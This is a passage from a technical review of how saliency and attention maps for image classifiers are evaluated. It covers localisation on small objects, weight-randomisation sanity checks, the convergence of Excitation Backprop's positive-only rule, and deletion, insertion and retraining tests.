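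Small objects remain difficult to locate. On 859 brain scans, where tumours cover a few percent of the picture, Grad-CAM hit the tumour in 19.9% of cases and SVD-Fusion CAM in 43.3%. Part of the difficulty is that an enlarged map peaks at the centre of one of its cells, so an object smaller than a cell can lie between two centres and be missed however good the weights are. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object needs to cover about four cells, two in each direction. Pituitary tumours cover only 0.9 cells of the deepest layer's 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM hit 1.3% of them.

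Adding a finer layer raised SVD-Fusion CAM's pointing score by 21.4 points for VOC objects covering less than 5% of the picture, but by only 1 point for those covering more than 35%. LICNN and Feedback CNN also add up maps from fine and coarse layers, which may explain part of their high pointing scores. But combining layers lowered the score of a method related to Grad-CAM from 20.5% to 18.7% on the brain scans.

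### Localisation without box training today

Tuning is a particular problem for methods that localise objects without training on boxes, because choosing a threshold or layer by box error requires the boxes these methods are meant to do without. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images, separate from the test images. With this tuning, five methods published after CAM did not improve on it substantially. Training a localiser directly on the annotated images worked better than any of these methods.

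The methods Choe and colleagues tested change how the classifier trains, so their result does not apply directly to feedback maps. But the papers on Excitation Backprop and STNet also used annotated images to choose thresholds and layers. A fair test would compare feedback methods with a supervised localiser trained on the same images.

Attention maps from a classifier trained only on image labels can now point to large objects reliably, but they are much less reliable for small objects and for showing an object's full extent. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) compared new maps with the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop on VGG-16, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) developed Excitation Backprop's backward rule further. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Playing the Network Backward* found that activation-map and perturbation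 methods scored highest in the pointing game. On a vision transformer, however, a modified form of relevance propagation located objects better than every other method tested, including some designed for transformers.

Such comparisons now largely omit the other feedback methods. Fong and colleagues did not include Feedback CNN, STNet or LICNN, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared only activation-map methods. The published scores for those three methods therefore still come from their own papers, where the methods' designers chose the networks, margins and box rules.

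## Whether the maps change when the network's weights are randomised

A map can score well on localisation without depending on anything the network has learned. A map that only traces edges will often fall on objects, because objects have edges and stand out from their backgrounds. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed checking for this directly by replacing the learned weights with random numbers and making the map again. The network can then no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained the network's answers should change.

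### The weight-randomisation test

The main version of the test starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works back towards the input, randomising one more layer at each step until every layer is random. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest as trained. Adebayo and colleagues applied both versions to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier they divided into 17 blocks, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared each new map with the original using rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones.

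The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed because they changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. The product of gradient and input gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after the weights of several blocks had been randomised, because the input image is one factor of the product. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost at once.

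Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, yet its guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero was still positive over most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to the guided backpropagation maps.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reports that one of these results came from a bug in the original code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers' weights were randomised. The maps do depend on the early layers, but not on the late ones, where the network decides between classes.

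### How guided backpropagation restores the image

The theorem of Nie and colleagues, that guided backpropagation in a random network roughly returns the input image, predicts this failure. They also explain why a trained VGG-16 behaves in a similar way. In its first fully connected layer, the incoming weights of different neurons have nearly the same distribution, so guided backpropagation sends almost the same picture, F, back from each of them. The map for a class is then a weighted average of identical pictures:

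Σ hₘ F / Σ hₘ = F

Here hₘ is the signal that neuron m receives from the class. The target class affects only these signals, and they cancel.

Training matters in the lower, convolutional layers, whose filters learn to respond to edges and other patterns. Patches without these patterns drop out of the map, so the guided map of a trained VGG-16 shows a clean outline, while the map of a random VGG-16 reproduces every detail of the photograph. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by mixing trained and random layers. Randomising all the fully connected layers left the map almost unchanged, whereas randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry.

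They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, but the guided map hardly changed, as you would expect if it mostly reproduces the picture.

This effect requires small filters. A filter that covers only a few pixels has few weights, so a moderate number of random filters is enough to rebuild each patch. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons, a fully connected network restored a 64 by 64 picture less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution also needs max-pooling, because the pooling switches carry enough information about the picture to restore most of it. A random network without max-pooling gives noise.

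### Products of non-negative matrices

Excitation Backprop uses a different backward rule from guided backpropagation, but Sixt and colleagues found that it has a similar weakness. They rewrote the positive-only rule as matrix multiplication. For each layer, let Z be a table in which each column belongs to one upper neuron and lists the shares of its signal that go to the lower neurons. The signal that reaches the bottom is

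r = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

where v is the starting signal for the target class. Every entry of every Z is zero or positive, and each column sums to one.

Suppose each layer has two neurons and the same table, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The upper-left neuron passes 70% of its signal to the lower-left neuron and 30% to the lower-right, and the upper-right neuron passes 40% and 60%. Class A's signal starts entirely on the left, and class B's starts entirely on the right. The cosine similarity in the last column is 1 when two signals have the same proportions and 0 when they are at right angles.

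| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.838 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 | 0.9999 |

The two classes start with nothing in common, but each layer multiplies the difference between their maps by 0.3, so after four layers the maps are almost the same.

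The same thing happens in larger layers. We can picture each column as an arrow. All the entries are non-negative, so the arrows lie within a quarter-turn of one another and form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each arrow with a non-negative mixture of the old ones, which can't lie outside the cone. The cone therefore never widens, and under fairly mild conditions it shrinks towards a single line as more matrices are multiplied.

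Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an endless sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Applied to any starting signal v, it gives

cγᵀ v = (γᵀ v) c

The bracket is a single number, so the starting signal can change the map's strength or sign but not its shape, which is always c.

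The proof follows the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns, sₙ. If the old columns have length one, two new columns are mixtures Σ aᵢvᵢ and Σ bⱼvⱼ, and their cosine is

Σ aᵢbⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖Σ aᵢvᵢ‖ ‖Σ bⱼvⱼ‖) ≥ sₙ

because each product vᵢ · vⱼ is at least sₙ, and a mixture is never longer than the sum of its amounts. The cosine therefore never falls, and it cannot exceed 1, so it must settle somewhere. If it settled below 1, it would still have to grow by at least a fixed factor at infinitely many steps, which is impossible.

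The argument requires that the matrices stay bounded in size, have no zero columns, and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The right-angle condition rules out cases where signals never mix. For example, if the left neuron passes everything to the left and the right neuron passes everything to the right, the two classes stay apart however many layers there are.

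Fully connected layers meet the conditions, but convolutions meet them only in part. A 1 by 1 convolution mixes channels but not positions, so the signals converge separately at each position. With 3 by 3 filters, the windows overlap and the positions mix slowly. Near the top of ResNet-50, where the grid is only 7 by 7, a few such layers are enough to mix most of the image.

The theorem alone does not establish how far the signals converge in a real network, which has a limited number of layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the entries were non-negative, the columns approached one another exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, they were identical to within rounding error.

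### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks on 200 validation images. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They ran three tests:

- **Random class:** make one map for the true class and one for a randomly chosen class, and measure their structural similarity.
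- **Random weights:** randomise the weights from the top down, and compare each map with the original.
- **Random signals:** replace the backward signal at a high layer with two sets of random numbers, send both down by the method's own rule, and measure their cosine similarity at each layer. Five random signals per image gave 1,000 backward paths in total.

The third measure, cosine similarity convergence, does not change the network's weights or outputs. It shows where in the backward pass the information from higher layers disappears.

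The maps for the true and the random class had a similarity very close to 1 with the positive-only rule, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several related methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the other methods. The random-weights test divided the methods into the same two groups. In the methods that converged, random signals reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 as they passed back towards the input. With the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

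In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine measure separately at each position, so a value near 1 means that the channels have the same proportions there. Two maps could still differ in how strongly they mark each position. The random-class test can detect such differences because it compares the finished maps.

These results apply to Excitation Backprop because it also uses the positive-only rule. *There and Back Again* tested Excitation Backprop directly on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and correlated the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely class. For plain Excitation Backprop, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested.

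Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers had not widely noticed the problem. Nobody knew what the correct map was, so people could blame the network for an odd one. Most ImageNet pictures also have one main object, so a map that ignores the class still looks right. The pointing game's difficult images, which show several classes, should have made the problem easier to see. But with VGG-16, guided backpropagation and plain Excitation Backprop, whose maps barely depend on the target class, did almost as well on these images as the gradient map, which does depend on it.

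### Why gradients and DeepLIFT keep the class

Ordinary gradients also pass through a product of matrices, but these matrices contain negative numbers, which can turn an arrow out of the cone. If the 0.4 in the example becomes −0.4, the signals after four layers are (−0.07, 0.24) for class A and (−0.32, −0.15) for class B, which are nearly at right angles.

Negative entries do not guarantee this. If the 0.3 becomes −0.3 as well, the signals are (0.575, −0.425) and (−0.567, 0.433), which have almost the same shape with opposite signs. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that relevance propagation with α = 2 and β = −1 still converged, although it includes negative contributions. With α = 5 and β = −4, it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

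DeepLIFT was the only modified backward rule that did not converge in tests by Sixt and colleagues. It compares each neuron's output with its output for a reference picture, such as a blurred copy, and passes these differences back through the network. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, just as evidence against a competing pattern can count in favour of the class. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the negative signals had kept it sensitive to the class.

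### Contrastive maps and mixed rules

Excitation Backprop's contrastive version uses negative weights only at the top layer, so below that layer the difference between its two maps passes through the same non-negative matrices as before. In the example, a contrastive signal of 1 and −1 shrinks to 0.0081 and −0.0081 after four layers. If the product of these matrices reached rank one exactly, its columns would all be the same, the positive and negative parts would cancel, and the contrastive map would be zero everywhere.

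The contrastive map works because the product of the layers' matrices does not fully converge to rank one, and rescaling makes the small remaining difference between classes visible. Adding more fully connected layers would shrink that difference, and Sixt and colleagues expect that the maps would then stop depending on the class again. Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer, which helps because fewer matrices are multiplied.

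In existing networks, the remainder contains useful information. *There and Back Again* found that contrastive Excitation Backprop had the correlation closest to zero of all the methods it compared. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran a similar test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with two datasets. The table gives the average correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes:

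| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Gradient map | 0.461 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

Li and colleagues point out that a low correlation is necessary for a good map but does not prove that the map is right. Two maps of unrelated noise would also have a correlation near zero.

Contrastive relevance propagation, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, makes a weaker correction. It subtracts a map that starts from all the other classes:

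max(0, map for the class − map for all other classes)

Each map is first scaled to sum to one. Both maps use the positive-only rule at every layer, including the top one, so neither uses any negative weights. In the example, subtracting the map for class B from the map for class A leaves 0.008 on the left and nothing on the right. Sixt and colleagues show a real picture of a cat and a dog for which the two VGG-16 maps differed by a tiny amount. Gu and his co-authors had attributed the lack of class sensitivity to missing ReLU masks and pooling switches. According to the matrix argument, the cause is different, and their subtraction does not remove it.

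Another remedy is to mix the rules of relevance propagation, using the basic rule, which includes negative contributions, in the fully connected layers and the α and β rule in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, these maps did change, but mostly in how strongly each region stood out. The details within a region stayed the same. Such a map may highlight the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat", but the pattern of fur and whiskers inside each region reveals little about the class. The mixture helped less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, so convergence starts almost at the top of the network.

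### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop relevance propagation. They start by pointing out that relevance propagation and guided backpropagation do badly on this test, yet beat gradient maps in tests that blur the highlighted parts of a picture and measure how the trained network responds.

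Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. Structural similarity includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would thus get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

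Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the higher layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally sized groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group's outputs are at least five times as large as the other's. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more at most about 6% of the time.

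Randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores clearly correlated with the original scores, because most of the signal bypassed that layer through the skip connections. Since the network had changed only slightly, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

According to Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods appeared to fail the randomisation test because of the task, not because they ignored the weights. In an image of a digit on a black background, for example, a map has little to mark except the digit.

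Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest measuring the change only where the network responds to the picture, and leaving out anything passed through skip connections. They admit that both refinements are hard to define for networks in general.

These objections are convincing against conclusions drawn from small differences in similarity scores, but they do not remove the problem with the positive-only rule. The random-class test keeps the trained weights and changes only the target class. Some agreement between the maps for two classes is reasonable, since both depend on the same lower layers. A correlation near 1 between the maps for the most and least likely classes is much harder to justify, because the network gave those classes very different scores. Noise cannot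 explain the correlation, since noise lowers similarity.

More recent papers have changed how they use the test without settling on a replacement:

- *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) randomised ResNet-34 from the top down and scored the maps by deleting the highlighted pixels instead of comparing pictures. This avoids rewarding noise. Maps from a fully random network still did slightly better than random maps, so the network's structure alone provides some information.
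- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and treated the result as one diagnostic among several, citing the criticisms by Binder and colleagues. It tested a form of relevance propagation that splits the network into a difference of two functions. Maps from a high layer changed most, and maps from layers nearer the image changed less.
- *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every layer at once, so no trained lower layers remained to preserve the map. On 100 ImageNet images, the correlation between its maps before and after was 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4%.

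*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

### Consequences for the five feedback methods

Of the five methods, researchers have tested only Excitation Backprop by randomising the network's weights. The plain map from VGG-16 failed the test because it hardly depends on the target class. The plain map may do better on ResNet-50 if the backward pass stops at a high layer, because the signal then passes through only one fully connected layer. It clearly beats guided backpropagation in the pointing game on that network, which suggests that some class information survives. The contrastive map changes with the target class on both networks, but researchers tested it by changing the class, not the weights.

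For the other methods, we have to infer the effect of randomisation from their backward rules. Recovering, the second half of the 2018 Feedback CNN, is the same as guided backpropagation when its threshold is zero, so the results for guided backpropagation apply directly to that version. The published method, however, uses the mean as its threshold and starts from neurons that Pruning has selected for the class. Randomising the top layers would probably change which neurons Pruning selects, and so which parts of the picture appear, but the detail within each part would probably stay the same.

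Pruning should pass the randomisation test, at least in its first round, because it selects neurons by their contribution weights in the original network. These are ordinary gradients, which can be positive or negative and depend on every layer above.

The outcome for the 2015 Feedback CNN is less certain, even though its map is also a gradient, because its gates can reopen and bring the map close to that of guided backpropagation. In the small network from the earlier comparison of Pruning with Recovering, the class score was h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁. With a penalty of 0.05 and steps of 0.1, the 2015 search lowers the gate of x₁ to about 0.8 in three rounds. By then, the gate of h₂ has fallen below a half, so x₁ starts to raise the score, and its gate is fully open again after seven rounds. The search ends with the same gates as Recovering.

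More generally, once the search has settled with a very small penalty, an active neuron's gate is open only if the signal from above is positive, which is the guided backpropagation rule. The published maps separated a dog from a cat, so the penalty or the limited number of rounds may have kept the gates from reaching this state. If this reasoning is right, maps for different classes should become more alike as the search continues, and this would be easy to test.

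STNet also multiplies non-negative matrices, but it drops so many connections that the theorem may not apply. Two neurons that keep no inputs in common have columns at right angles, which is one of the excluded cases. If each neuron kept a single winner, the paths from two classes would be separate until they reached the same neuron and identical below it. STNet maps could therefore be very sensitive to the class in one picture and insensitive in another. A random-class test would be especially useful because STNet usually keeps several winners and the paths can meet at many points in VGG-16's fully connected layers.

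LICNN's gradient-based map should change when the top layers are randomised, because its contribution weights depend on those layers. In the response-based map, randomising them would change only which positions are blocked. Strong responses in the lower layers would mostly remain, so this map could look much the same even if the network no longer recognised anything.

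## Whether removing the highlighted regions or neurons changes the decision

A map may pass the weight-randomisation test and still mark regions that had little effect on the network's decision. Removal tests check this effect more directly. Researchers remove whatever the map marks, run the same network again and measure how far the score for the target class falls. They usually remove pixels, but they can also remove the hidden neurons that feedback methods select.

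### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two most common removal tests. Deletion has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability of the target class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell early, so the map had found pixels that mattered.

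Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area under the curve is good. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn to Rank*.

Suppose a photograph of a boat consists of four equal parts. The network gives "boat" a probability of 0.9, of which the water contributes 0.6, the hull 0.2, the sail 0.1 and the sky nothing. Map A ranks the parts as water, hull, sail, sky, while map B ranks them as hull, sail, water, sky.

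| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

Each interval adds its width times the average of the values at its two ends. The total is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.2125 for map A and 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.65 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.4375 for map B. Map A does better because its total is lower, although map B would do better on a localisation test because its top two parts lie on the boat.

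If a blank picture scores zero, the insertion areas are 0.69 for map A and 0.46 for map B. For each map, the two areas add up to 0.9, because the contributions add and insertion restores exactly what deletion removes. In such a case, the two tests always rank maps in the same order. They can disagree when parts of the picture interact or when the tests use different fill-ins. For example, suppose either of two headlights is enough to identify a car, and a map ranks one headlight first and the other last. The map does very well on insertion, because restoring the first headlight is enough to identify the car. It does very badly on deletion, because the other headlight keeps the probability high until the end.

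### Pictures with holes

The main weakness of these tests is that a picture with holes is unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall whatever the holes cover. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of holes reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore contained most of the necessary information, and the ordinary network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

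A fill-in can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region restored on a plain background may look like a balloon, so they use a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and they aim "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This aim favours whichever fill-in disrupts the classifier most, even if the disruption has little to do with the missing content.

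*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes a search for the smallest mask that lowers a class's probability. Such a search can lower the probability by adding artifacts to the image rather than hiding the object. When masked areas were filled with a constant value, one mask drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of covering the pole in the picture. Keeping the mask smooth and shifting it randomly by a few pixels reduced the problem.

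Ordinary maps can benefit from the same effect by accident. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested versions of several maps that were guaranteed to stay stable under small changes to the picture. On ResNet-18, the gradient map and guided backpropagation located objects almost at random, yet deleting their top pixels made the network's confidence drop steeply. The likely cause was a grid-like pattern in the maps, which left a matching pattern of holes in the picture. A more natural fill-in may not fully solve this. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled the holes by inpainting, which continues the surrounding picture into the gap. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a blank picture to the real one, still produced by far the steepest initial fall, which then stalled. The review links this pattern to adversarial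 examples, small changes that mislead a network without removing the object.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing parts of breast MRI scans. Their classifier was a vision transformer that sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, with an accuracy of 57% on 116 test scans. A transformer splits a picture into patches, so they could also leave patches out of the computation altogether. They tested seven kinds of map, removing 5% of the scan at a time. The table gives the deletion areas for three of the maps and for a random order:

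| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | White | Scan's lowest intensity | Patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, a random order did about as well as the best maps, and slightly better than HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of gradients. When the patches were left out instead, every map in the table clearly beat the random order. The relative ranking of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also changed with the fill-in, but this is weaker evidence because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. Convolutional networks cannot leave out patches, because their filters slide over the whole image and need a value at every position.

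Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each map over the three classes to remove its dependence on the target class. This raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over the random order therefore came from information about the target class, although the averaged version also treated negative gradients differently.

### Retraining after removal

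Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar pictures by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes a map for every training and test picture and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the new network's accuracy drops, the removed pixels held information that the others could not supply. The test requires a lot of computation. Covering 18 methods and three datasets, with five runs for each setting, meant training about 1,350 networks.

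They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, removing inputs in this order quickly lowered the accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random order on photographs. Two other methods did much better. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of a picture, then one averages the squares of those gradients and the other takes their variance.

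However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If a map correctly marks the water as the original network's reason for answering "boat", ROAR removes the water from every picture, and the new network may learn to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the map gets a poor score even though it described the original network correctly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant evidence is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

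ROAR also favours blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In a CIFAR-10 test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which produce smooth maps, did slightly better than InputIBA, which produces more detailed ones. Smoothing InputIBA's map brought it level with them. This is probably because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but can't do this when a solid block is removed. LICNN's maps and the summed maps of Feedback CNN are fairly smooth, so ROAR would probably favour them too.

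ROAD (remove and debias) is a successor that needs less computation because it keeps the original network instead of retraining it. It makes the removed pixels less conspicuous by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If a strip has the values 2, missing, missing and 8, the two gaps become 4 and 6 before the noise, since each is then the average of the values beside it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD has the same bias towards blurry maps.

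### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Several recent experiments measured localisation and the effect of removal on the same maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one version normally. For the other, they added a penalty that pushes the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan to match the flipped or cropped map of the original. Neither version used the tumour outlines in training. The results are averages over five splits of the patients:

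| | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of map on tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose clearly, but the three removal tests gave conflicting results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation between splits. Because the two columns describe different networks, part of any change could come from differences in how well each network handles images with missing regions.

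Caution is warranted with this dataset because earlier work had shown that tumour type can be predicted from parts of the scans outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks classified more than 94% of scans correctly, yet fewer than 13% of the maps peaked on the tumour. If the networks used other parts of the scan, a map that moved onto the tumour would look better but explain the decision less well.

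Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a similar split between two versions of SVD-Fusion CAM. On brain scans, adding a finer layer raised the pointing score from 25.8% to 43.3%. But in a deletion test on 180 scans, it raised the area under the curve, where lower is better, from 0.453 to 0.510, compared with 0.465 for Grad-CAM. Insertion scores hardly changed, at 0.845 and 0.847. They attribute the worse deletion score to the test itself, arguing that with the finer map it removes scattered pixels, which does less damage than removing a solid block. They add that altered scans are especially far from the training data, and that on ordinary photographs the finer version did no worse than the other. This explanation is plausible, but the finer layer may also have moved the map towards the tumour and away from what the network used. Repeating the test with solid blocks of equal size would help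 distinguish between these explanations.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results for gliomas show how a faithful map can score poorly on localisation. Gliomas and meningiomas covered similar areas, but the maps were far less concentrated on gliomas, with a lift of 1.73 compared with 4.20. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the annotated outline. If the classifier uses that swelling, a faithful map should mark it, which will lower its localisation score. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation, and covering the swelling while leaving the tumour visible would test it.

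*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for networks that label every pixel. The benchmark replaces the top 20% of pixels inside the target object with the average colour and measures the relative drop in the class's probability across the object, then repeats this with the top 20% outside the object. The "off-target leakage" is the size of the second drop divided by the first.

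The tests covered three networks and two sets of photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a method that covers squares of the picture and records the effect had an average drop of 0.52 inside the object, compared with 0.29 for a gradient-based method. Part of this advantage arises because the method makes its map in much the same way as the benchmark tests it. Combining the two kinds of map gave a larger drop than the gradient-based method alone in all 17 runs. Insertion nearly reversed the ranking, with the broadest maps on top. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that insertion starts far from the original picture, which favours broad maps because they restore evidence from many places.

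In the leakage score, Sakib and colleagues treat an effect from outside the object as a fault, but a faithful map should mark the surroundings if the network relies on them. For the gradient-based method, the change from outside averaged 0.98 on VOC, but it was about 2.57 for DeepLabV3 and only 0.27 and 0.12 for the other two networks.

### Tests of Excitation Backprop

Of the five feedback methods, Excitation Backprop has the most evidence from removal tests. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 PASCAL VOC photographs, recorded how much covering each patch changed the class score, and measured the rank correlation between these changes and several maps. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive Excitation Backprop, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The contrastive map was close to Grad-CAM, but all four correlations are low.

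*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* shows a picture on which the contrastive map failed this test. The map highlighted a truck's back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. This is a single example, chosen to show the advantage of a competing method.

Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, removed pixels from 1,000 ImageNet pictures that VGG-16 had classified with full confidence, to compare ordinary maps with versions sharpened using the outputs of earlier layers. Sharpening improved Grad-CAM's result clearly but Excitation Backprop's only slightly, possibly because Excitation Backprop's maps already contained much of the useful detail.

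A test of related methods suggests that contrastive subtraction can hurt faithfulness. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) compared ordinary relevance propagation with two contrastive versions. The contrastive maps placed a larger share of their relevance on the object but did worse in tests of faithfulness, apparently because subtraction often removes regions the network uses. If a dog's fur supports both "dog" and "cat", subtracting the "cat" map can erase the fur even though it contributed to the "dog" score. Contrastive Excitation Backprop also removes shared evidence, so it may have the same weakness.

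Synthetic pictures avoid the problem of holes because their makers control which parts matter. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good map should mark the sphere. They tested ten methods on 39,761 questions about single objects, counting only correct answers. The first column below gives the average share of the map on the right object. The second gives the share of the map's highest pixels that fell on the object, using as many pixels as the object has.

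| Method | Share of map on object | Share of top pixels on object |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, best setting | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 |
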